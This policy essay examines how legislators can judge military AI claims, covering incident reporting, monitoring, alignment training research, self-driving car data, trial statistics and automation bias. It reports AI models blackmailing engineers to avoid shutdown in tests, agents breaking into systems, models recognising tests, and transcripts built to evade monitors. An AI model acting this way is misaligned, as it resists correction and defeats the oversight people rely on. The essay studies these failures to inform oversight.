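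An equally frank public report on a weapon would show an enemy how to defeat it. If the report listed the conditions in which a seeker confuses a tractor with a tank, for example, the enemy could use that list to camouflage its tanks. The practice can continue with two versions of the report, a full one for cleared officials, legislators and staff, and a public summary of what the testers examined and who checked it. But redaction is risky even for civilian models, because the passages a company or ministry most wants to withhold may be the ones that show a safeguard failing.

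In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users, fixes what goes wrong and then admits more users. Armed forces do something similar when they field equipment to one unit first. But a peacetime exercise has no real enemy, so early users may find few of the faults that matter. Staged release also relies on being able to withdraw a faulty system quickly, and withdrawal is slow once people depend on the system. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, even though it wanted to.

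Armed forces could instead release a weapon in stages by setting, starting where a mistake would do the least harm. A seeker might be used first against objects over open water, then against vehicles in empty country, and near civilians only after it has a track record in both settings. The Directive already allows a new review when a weapon's environment changes substantially, so this would need no new legal concept. In wartime, urgent demand would put pressure on armed forces to rush or skip stages.

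Incident reporting depends most heavily on records. Anthropic found the first three of its break-ins by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Having a Claude model do the reviewing is a little uncomfortable, but few organisations could have carried out a search of that size.

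Companies also choose when to report. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow its development after an agent being tested hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, in July. X-Risk Daily reported that the hack had surprised officials. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien complain that OpenAI acknowledged the hack only at the end of July, and that it later proved much worse than the first announcements implied. They campaign against building superhuman AI and are not neutral, but the delay they describe is a common weakness of voluntary reporting.

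After a failed strike, there may be no transcript to search. The munition has exploded, the site may be in enemy hands, and the people who know best what happened may be dead. An armed force would have to deliberately gather evidence from radio data, footage from other aircraft and reports by residents. It would also need somewhere to keep it, such as the military incident repository some members of Congress have proposed.

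### Classified networks and lost connections

Developers monitor civilian use by running automatic classifiers on the questions and answers that pass through their servers. If a classifier flags a customer who seems to be planning a cyberattack, for example, staff may review the case and close the account.

On a classified network, such as the ones where the Pentagon ran Claude, the developer can't see the questions and answers because they stay on hardware the government controls. Even if a developer supplied its classifiers along with the model, the alerts would go to the customer.

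The customer could do the monitoring instead, and in some ways would do it better. A military lawyer who reads the logs will recognise an unlawful targeting request that a company's classifier might miss. But the people reading the logs may serve under the people who wrote the requests. Monitoring inside a ministry therefore needs someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, with access to the logs and a duty to report.

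Even that option is unavailable while a device operates without a connection. A munition may have no link because the enemy is jamming it or because transmitting would reveal its position. A reusable drone or a truck such as Palantir's Titan can store a log for engineers to read afterward. A single-use munition can send data only until its link fails, often shortly before the events an investigator needs to examine.

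Monitoring is also getting harder on civilian networks. Anthropic's researchers have built a test, SLEIGHT-Bench, from transcripts that exploit the blind spots of leading monitoring systems, according to Anthropic's index of alignment research. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported a similar change for GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey's team at Anthropic wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly instead. An armed force that wanted this kind of monitoring would probably need the developer's tools and help, since it requires access to the weights and detailed knowledge of the model.

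Usage policies depend on monitoring, because a company cannot punish a breach it doesn't detect. On a classified network or a disconnected device, the company has to rely on the customer's promise to comply, and "any lawful use" terms remove most of what the customer promises. When anyone can download a model's weights, as with the OpenAI models in the Pentagon's swarm trial, the developer has no account to close. A company can also change its policy, as OpenAI did when it dropped its ban on military use in 2024. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI has since signed a deal with the weapons maker Anduril.

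A usage policy still matters at the time of sale, because a company can refuse a contract for a purpose it knows about. Legislators learn from such a refusal that the company doubts its product. After delivery, the company can enforce the policy like any other contract term, but only if the customer is willing to disclose how it uses the model.

Technical limits might last longer than contractual ones. Anthropic's index describes a method that confines knowledge with both civilian and military uses to separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. A model delivered without a module would lack that knowledge wherever it ran. This is early research, and a customer who holds the weights might be able to train the knowledge back in.

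### Alignment training

Developers usually build restraint into a model through alignment training. After the model has learned to predict text, they train it further on examples of good conduct and reward answers that fit their principles. They cannot write an example for every situation, so much depends on whether the training generalises, meaning that the model also behaves well in situations unlike the examples.

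In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nearly all of the relevant safety training had consisted of conversations. This was enough for a chatbot, but the good behaviour did not carry over when the model acted by itself with software tools. Moving from conversation to weapons targeting would be a bigger change than moving from conversation to software tools.

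The researchers then tried several remedies on older Claude models. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A third set of examples, quite unlike the tests, showed the AI advising a person who faced an ethical dilemma. It worked as well as a test-like set 28 times its size, and the resulting model also behaved best on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

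So some alignment training generalises, and teaching a model the reasons for correct behaviour seems to work better than drilling the behaviour itself. But the same work shows that a good test score can mislead a buyer. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero, but in situations very different from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A ministry that sees a perfect score should ask whether the supplier trained the model on cases similar to the test.

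Other results are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise fixes for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had good public benchmarks, whereas bad targeting advice is harder to measure and many of the realistic examples are secret. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models given identical alignment training can still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their principles they were trained on beforehand. An evaluator who knows only the last stage of training may therefore misjudge the model.

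Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who got their good results from methods they selected after others failed. Lindsey's statement is also easier to believe because it is an admission against the company's interest.

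Military contractors often put a developer's model inside a product with its own name and instructions, and the developer's safety results may not apply to that product. Kutasov and colleagues found that in one test Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Contractors would therefore have to repeat the safety tests on the finished product.

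A model can also break a rule that it states correctly. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, run with safeguards off and internet access on, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person. This did not make attacks less frequent, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often. Still, a language model's ability to explain the principle of distinction correctly in an interview does not show that it will follow the principle during a task.

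Most of this research is irrelevant to the vision model in a munition, because that model only labels what its camera sees and has no written principles to follow or ignore. It can misidentify a vehicle, but it can't be persuaded to do something or refrain from it. With language models, someone must also decide whose principles to teach. Civilian training makes a model reluctant to help hurt people, while a military customer wants help with lawful attacks. Whoever decides how the model should treat a doubtful target is making policy.

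### How well the practices work on home ground

A safety practice that is weak in civilian use will still be weak in war. The most useful outside check on Anthropic's practices so far came from three METR researchers in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

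Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

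The argument that persuaded METR does not apply to weapons. It was that a model of modest ability working inside an office is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because it would have to deceive its overseers and carry out a long plan. A seeker attached to a warhead can kill the wrong people without any plan. Weapons safety would therefore have to depend more on safeguards and alignment training, which METR found least convincing.

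The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing. After feedback, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but kept its conclusions. Even so, the public has seen more outside scrutiny of this report than of any autonomous weapon's senior review.

Another weakness of the tests is that models increasingly recognise them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested and choosing the most ethical action. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Anthropic lists undetected test awareness among the limitations of its August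 report.

### AI safety and safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that what the AI industry calls safety is not safety engineering as the term is used in aviation or nuclear power. She was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, when the company was developing a risk framework for its coding tool Codex.

Safety engineers start from a system with a specific job. They list the ways it could hurt someone, decide how often each failure is tolerable, and design the system to stay within those limits. They then have to show, with evidence that an independent body can check, that it does so under the conditions of use. An aircraft does not carry passengers until this is done. AI developers tend to start from a general-purpose model. They measure its behaviour on benchmarks, compare the results with thresholds they wrote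 themselves, and release it for uses that nobody has listed.

In a post, the AI Now Institute applies this criticism to military AI. It argues that nobody can evaluate these systems in the abstract, and that companies have often supported safety-critical claims with benchmarks that have little to do with those claims. Without legal standards, people with an interest in selling the systems end up setting the thresholds. Companies keep secret how they built a model, and militaries classify how they used it. The institute also objects to excusing today's failures by pointing to abilities that AI may have in future. It concludes that the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until sufficient assurance exists.

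The weaker of frontier developers' two answers is that they have begun to argue like safety engineers. Anthropic's August report sets out its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, with supporting evidence and a list of limitations. This resembles a nuclear operator's safety case, but mostly in form. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks.

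Traditional safety engineering methods would miss some important failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better because it had noticed it was being tested, which a jet engine cannot do. Engineers also cannot list everything people might type into a language model, the way they can list the loads on a wing. AI safety researchers discovered test recognition and motivated reasoning by studying models closely, and a safety engineer who ignored their work would certify systems on misleading evidence.

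This answer adds to Khlaaf's method. Her criticism is nearly all correct for a munition's vision model, because the job is narrow enough to specify and the failures are mostly errors that can be counted in trials. For a language model in a targeting cell, an evaluator needs both disciplines. If the supplier cannot state the model's purpose precisely enough to test it, the army should not give it that role. A moratorium on all military AI goes further than the argument requires, because a lack of evidence for a targeting model is little reason to ban software that schedules aircraft maintenance. It makes more sense to demand evidence for each use, and to demand the most where a mistake would kill someone.

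### What companies know, and what they may not

A supplier makes many choices that affect whether an army can use a system lawfully. Bruun and Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), list some of them in a post for the Red Cross's blog on humanitarian law. The supplier selects the training data, chooses the level of autonomy, decides how to test the system, and sets the score at which the system classifies something as a target. A lower score produces more targets and more mistakes, and an engineer may choose one without considering it a legal matter.

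Few suppliers seem to advertise expertise in international humanitarian law. Bruun and Goussac found few references to it on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Shield AI, Anthropic, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. Several firms, including Thales, Northrop Grumman and Microsoft, present themselves as responsible or ethical but do not mention complying with humanitarian law as part of this.

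The finding is only suggestive. Bruun and Goussac do not explain how they searched, and a website is a poor guide to who works in a legal department, since a large arms maker may employ such lawyers without advertising for them. Still, the pattern appears across frontier developers, defence AI firms and traditional arms makers. A legislator can easily test it by asking a company who on the product team has training in the law of armed conflict.

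Bruun and Goussac explain that even a well-designed system can contribute to a legal violation if soldiers use it in surroundings it was not built for or do not understand its limits. Hiring more lawyers would therefore not make a weapon "lawful by design", a phrase now common in diplomatic talks. The legal duty rests primarily with the state. Bruun and Goussac want governments to keep their own capacity to check suppliers' claims, which raises the question of who would run the tests.

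Governments cannot yet do all of that checking alone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that militaries around the world have expressed concern about lacking the AI expertise to update their doctrine and rules, and that certification procedures designed for conventional weapons offer little guidance on AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers involved at every stage of regulation. Most of them are researchers who also want to protect their field from secrecy and travel restrictions, but the shortage of expertise they describe is plausible because armies began buying these models only recently.

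Frontier developers can fill part of this gap. They know how language models fail in practice, including in ways a buyer would not think to look for, such as recognising a test. They have run agents on a large scale inside their own companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an outside assessment of the risks, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers also have the tools to look inside a model and the staff to search millions of transcripts after an accident.

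Developers do not learn from civilian safety work what a decoy looks like in infrared, how tired an officer is at four in the morning, or what military advantage a bridge offers. The armed forces know those things or can find out, but they need the developer's help to learn how a model came to behave as it does. Only the developer knows what went into the training data and what changed between versions, so a ministry that installs an update without asking what changed may be using a system that nobody has tested for its purpose.

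## Judging a claim that a weapon, or the person supervising it, is reliable enough

Self-driving cars are the civilian use of AI closest to autonomous weapons. A self-driving car moves through places its maker does not control, identifies what its sensors detect, and can kill someone if it gets this wrong. Unlike weapons, the cars have a public record of failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes while the automation is engaged.

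In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) uses those reports to work out how AI is likely to fail in weapons. She is an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, and the Office of Naval Research partly funded the work. She sorts California's 2023 self-driving car crashes into four types. The last column below adds what a similar failure might look like in a munition.

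| Type of crash | Share | Example | Possible equivalent in a munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the vehicle behind hits it | The seeker locks on to a shadow or a warm rock |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | A pedestrian lands in the car's path | A civilian runs into the target area |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate, or drives into a flooded road | The seeker overlooks people next to the target |
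| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but leaves too little room | The weapon picks the right target and a dangerous angle of attack |

According to Cummings, developers had expected only the missed detections and the planning mistakes, which made up 17% of the crashes. The other two types emerged after the cars were on real roads. This is her main argument against relying on simulation, since programmers can simulate only the hazards they have thought of. A weapon tested only in a simulator could reach the battlefield with its most common fault still undiscovered.

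Her example of an unexpected action is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier but had sped up. It braked when it detected her, hit her, and then lost track of her because it had no sensors underneath. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Its cameras had recorded her and its accelerometers had registered the impact, but the software did not combine the two to infer that she was under the car. A munition could similarly detect a family entering a house, detect only the house half a minute later, and fail to infer that the family was inside.

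Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges, perhaps sharing the cost with companies, and to agree on specific test protocols through the UN, NATO or smaller partnerships. She looks abroad partly because the US government has cut its own AI testing staff. She opposes a ban on AI in weapons because the same AI can run a smart home device or plan an airliner's route. That argument is weak, since a law can forbid one use of a technology and allow the others, but the case for test ranges doesn't depend on it.

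### Waymo's two records

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most useful figures. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

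These are a company's own figures, but they are better than most. The crash counts come from the reports NHTSA requires, anyone can download the data, and Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison adjusts for the roughly one in three injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police, but the reduction would still be about three-quarters without that adjustment. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and also finds a reduction in crashes.

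Cummings finds it worrying that half of the self-driving crashes were rear-end collisions, compared with about 30% for human drivers. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are also front-to-rear collisions, 88 in all, but human drivers would have had 169 over the same distance. The share of rear-end collisions is high mainly because Waymo's cars have so few crashes of other kinds. Phantom braking is still a real fault, and Cummings says it has no known cure, but the share of rear-end collisions does not show how often it occurs.

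Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company has had problems. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving Waymo cars and closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that construction crews had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

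On 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. It says there were no collisions or injuries, but at the end of the month its only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo had already attempted a repair in June, when it issued a recall because its cars were driving past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

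According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

The good record and the bad one can both be accurate, because a car can be very safe over the average mile and still be unsafe in a setting that makes up a small fraction of those miles. The cars also run much the same software, so they are all likely to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. An army that buys a thousand identical munitions has the same problem. Even if their average failure rate is low, they are likely to fail together when used on a kind of terrain that their software handles badly.

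California could act because the incidents happened in public, the company had to keep records, and an outside regulator had the power to stop the service. None of these conditions holds for a munition over enemy territory.

### The help from remote staff

Cummings argues that no company runs a truly self-driving car, because all of them rely on people in remote centres who interpret difficult scenes or take control. She therefore calls any claim that AI drives better than humans false.

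Waymo disputes part of this. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its remote agents advise the cars but do not steer them, and about 70 are on duty at any time. Seventy people are far too few to watch over a fleet of thousands, so the cars must do most of the driving unaided. How much help the cars get is unknown. When Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

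Markey criticizes the industry, but he also found a case in which the human made the error. Federal investigators established that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had assured Markey that its cars can reject a bad suggestion.

Waymo's 82% therefore describes a car with human help on call. That is a fair measure for a taxi, because the passenger gets both, but the wrong one for a weapon whose link the enemy will try to jam. Several car companies told Markey that a car which loses contact usually pulls over and waits, but a loitering munition in the air can't pull over. A supplier that reports a success rate from trials with a working link should count how often an operator stepped in during those trials, and should have to repeat them without a link.

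### Why combat cannot supply the mileage

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate at that level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

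Ten years later Waymo has covered nearly 275 million miles, but it did so while carrying passengers, so most of its evidence came after release. Society could tolerate that because the cars were fairly safe from the start and most of their crashes were minor, whereas a weapon's mistake is quite likely to kill someone.

Each use of a weapon in combat also produces worse data. Police and insurers establish who was hurt in a car crash, but an attacker may never learn who was in a vehicle it struck. Waymo can compare itself with human drivers because the police record crashes and state agencies estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps a comparable count of how often soldiers looked at a vehicle and rightly held their fire. Results also go out of date sooner in combat because the enemy adapts.

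Armed forces can close some of this gap by testing a seeker without a warhead. An aircraft can carry the seeker over a range for hours while the seeker records what it would have attacked, which yields many trials at a tolerable price. But these trials take place over friendly ground, with targets that the testers put there, so they are only partial evidence of how the seeker would perform in war.

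### How many clean trials a claim needs

The arithmetic behind the 275 million miles works for weapons too. Suppose that a weapon has a probability *p* of failing each time. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers then ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run becomes implausible, and by convention they draw the line at a 5% chance:

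(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

A demonstration with 30 hits in 30 trials shows only that the weapon fails less than about one time in ten. Hitting 300 out of 300 would show that it fails less than about one time in a hundred. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 4,700 if one fails.

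The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions in use match those in the trials. Three thousand passes over the same six tanks on the same sunny afternoon are closer to a handful of trials than to 3,000. If an army wants the same assurance in each of six settings (desert, forest and city, by day and by night), it needs about 18,000 failure-free trials. Simulation can supply large numbers of trials quickly, but they are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator matches real conditions, which has to be checked with physical tests.

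A manufacturer could object that this is too strict because it treats every weapon as a complete unknown. Engineers can reasonably give some weight to an earlier version's long record if the new version differs only slightly. The objection is sound for a new fuse but much weaker for a retrained vision model, because retraining can change the model's behaviour in ways nobody predicted.

A legislator should also ask whether the failure rate is per launch or per object seen. A munition that looks at 500 objects during a flight and misjudges 1 in 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one mistake on every flight, which is far worse than one failure in 1,000 launches.

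### Why most alarms can be false

Makers of recognition software often quote accuracy, but a high figure can mislead even when it is true. Suppose a recogniser has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of lawful targets, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 95% of everything else. Suppose also that it scans 10,000 objects, of which 1 in 100 is a lawful target.

Suppose the recogniser scans 100 lawful targets and 9,900 other objects. It flags 95 of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are right, so about five alarms in six point at something that nobody may lawfully attack.

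The recogniser hasn't malfunctioned. Innocent objects are so common in this setting that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are targets. The same device does very differently elsewhere:

| Lawful targets among the objects seen | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The top row might describe an armoured column on an empty plain, and the bottom rows a town where a few fighters live among thousands of residents. A supplier could advertise "95% accuracy" for all four. The figure is close to meaningless unless the supplier also says how common real targets were in the test and how common they are where the army plans to use the device. Test sets often contain about as many targets as other objects, because this is efficient for training and comparing models, so their results look like the top row.

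Better specificity helps a lot. If the recogniser wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 innocent objects instead of 1 in 20, about 91% of its alarms would be right even where 1 object in 100 is a target. But to prove a rate that low, testers need thousands of trials on innocent objects alone, without a false alarm, in the kind of place where the weapon will operate. Repeated looks at the same object help less than one might hope, because whatever made a tractor resemble a tank in the first frame is usually still there in the tenth.

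### Whether a supervisor catches the mistakes

The usual answer to these numbers is to have a person check each alarm. How much this helps depends on how independently the person judges. Suppose an officer reviews the 590 alarms and judges nine out of ten correctly, without being influenced by the machine. The officer approves about 86 real targets and about 50 mistakes. This raises the share of correct strikes from 16% to 63%, but more than a third would still be wrong. If the same officer approves half of the alarms without really looking, the share of correct strikes drops to about 25%.

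Which of these results is closer to the truth depends on automation bias. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on it, framed as drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants didn't know that. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

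In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants were right 72% of the time before hearing from the robot. When it disagreed, they changed their identification in 58% of cases, and their accuracy in those trials fell to 54%. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, they switched in 67% of cases and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. In both experiments, they also reversed their decisions about firing in more than 60% of the cases where the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, people became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement carried no information.

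A humanlike appearance hardly mattered. In the second experiment, people switched 65% of the time even when the robot gave its opinion only in a text box. Removing a friendly voice from a targeting screen would therefore probably do little good.

How far this applies to soldiers is uncertain. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend tests on people with relevant expertise. The participants could not find out whether they or the robot had been right, and many were unsure of what they had seen, so it wasn't foolish to defer to a partner who might know better. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so part of the effect may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. But officers who approve strikes often work under similar conditions, with ambiguous images, little time and no reliable word afterwards on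 whether they were right. They will have the same reasons to defer, and a real system will be right often enough to earn more trust than one that gives random advice.

The study suggests that officers could commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's, or see its recommendation only if they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. The measures should be tested on targeting decisions before anyone assumes they work there.

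The remedy may be irrelevant for fast weapons. Cummings argues that weapons in flight move too quickly for people to oversee them meaningfully, and concludes that people should focus on certifying the system beforehand. This is right for a munition in its last seconds, but less convincing for a list of names on an officer's screen, where commanders have often chosen to allow little time.

### The reported case of Lavender

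The best-known account of such a list is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation that relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 as a possible militant, and its list of potential targets at one point held as many as 37,000 people. Fortune said it could not verify the officers' claims.

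The officers described very little checking. According to the account in Longreads (2024), the army gave sweeping approval to use the lists early in the war and did not require anyone to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said that people were often only a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each name, just to make sure the target was male. They reportedly did this even though the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

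The Israeli military rejects this picture of the human role. It confirms that intelligence officers use AI but says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to a Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) column critical of the practice. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, notes that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The dispute is about what the reviewers did, and outsiders can't settle it without the logs.

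If the officers' account is accurate, a 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 names means about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The 10% must refer to the people on the list, because if Lavender had wrongly flagged a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million residents, the list would have been several times longer. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 26 eight-hour days.

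What a reviewer checks matters even more than how long the check takes. Confirming that a target is male catches the mistake of targeting a woman who is carrying a militant's phone, but not the more likely mistake of targeting a man whose contacts and movements happen to resemble a militant's. A reviewer could do this check perfectly for an hour and still miss most of the system's errors.

The reported shortcuts followed from an instruction that officers did not have to look further, so automation bias does not fully explain them. Training or screen design might reduce that habit of mind, but better software would not have changed the instruction, and a rule that merely requires a human decision would not have forbidden it.

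### Is decision support safer than autonomy?

Khlaaf argues that the distinction between a decision-support system and an AI-driven autonomous weapon is superficial in practice, because usually all that separates them is a human who is likely to suffer from automation bias. If Anthropic admits that its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, she says, they must also be too unreliable to support targeting. She adds that the same reasoning counts against the company's proposal for autonomous drone swarms.

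Part of Cummings's case against generative AI is dated or too general. She writes that it is often only about 50% accurate and is unlikely to solve tasks unlike its training data, but she doesn't name the tasks. She also argues that it can't do mathematics reliably, based on tests of GPT-4 and other models of its generation. Current models are far stronger, especially at mathematics. However, mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof line by line. No comparable check exists for a claim that a certain man is a militant, so a buyer can infer little about targeting from progress on problems with checkable answers.

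The stronger reply to Khlaaf is that the reliability a tool needs depends on what happens after it gives an answer, so there is no contradiction in calling a model good enough for one job and not for another. Doctors use screening tests whose alarms are mostly false, which is acceptable because a slower, better test follows before anyone operates. A recogniser that is right in 16% of its alarms could similarly help analysts decide where to point a better camera, but using it to release a weapon would be indefensible.

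This reply works only if the second test uses evidence that the first tool did not, and the person who runs it has the time and authority to say no. If the officer sees only the machine's own summary and has 20 seconds, Khlaaf is right, and the system is about as dangerous as an autonomous one. Her argument therefore holds for some uses of decision support but not others, and a supplier that relies on the distinction should show which kind it is selling.

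Decision support also covers a wide range of work, including translating an intercepted message, summarising a report and proposing a person to kill. Errors are easier to recover from in the first two, but they can still affect a decision to strike. A summary might drop the word "possibly", for example, and an officer might later read it as confirmation of a target, without anyone having recommended a strike.

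Critics also object to the wording of company limits. A developer that rules out "fully autonomous" weapons can still supply the software that finds a target, identifies it, tracks it and recommends the attack, as long as a person presses a button at the end. Such a weapon is almost fully autonomous but falls outside the limit, and if the person always presses the button, it will kill the same people as a fully autonomous one. The limit might even reassure the public while changing little.

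Defenders of the limits can answer that autonomy can't be measured by the share of the work a machine does. A person may do a tiny share of the work and still make the final decision, like a judge who signs a warrant that detectives spent months preparing. A named person who must approve each strike can also refuse an unlawful one and can face trial for approving it. A limit that rules out only weapons with no human approval at all is still worth having, since such weapons can make mistakes faster and in greater numbers than an officer approving each strike could.

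These are good reasons to keep a human decision, but they assume that the person actually decides. The warrant comparison shows this, because a judge who signed every warrant within 20 seconds would offer no protection either. The critics are therefore right about any limit that requires only a human's presence. They are wrong to conclude that no limit can work, since one can be based on what the person knows, how long they have and whether they can refuse without penalty. Writing those conditions into a statute is a separate drafting problem.

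Testers can measure whether a particular supervisor meets such a standard. During an exercise, they can insert known mistakes into the system's recommendations and count how many the officers reject. They can also compare officers working alone with officers using the system. In the first experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people scored 72% alone but roughly 63% overall once they had the robot's random advice. A supplier with a good product should be able to show that officers do better with its system than alone, including on the cases where the system is wrong. A supplier that has never run the comparison has no evidence that the person in the loop is a safeguard.

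## Finding the interests behind an industry proposal

A supplier can sincerely believe in its product without such evidence, and the supplier earns more if legislators share that belief. Legislators therefore have reason to look at what a company stands to gain before relying on its advice, though a possible gain does not show that the advice is wrong.

### Conflict of interest, capture and lobbying

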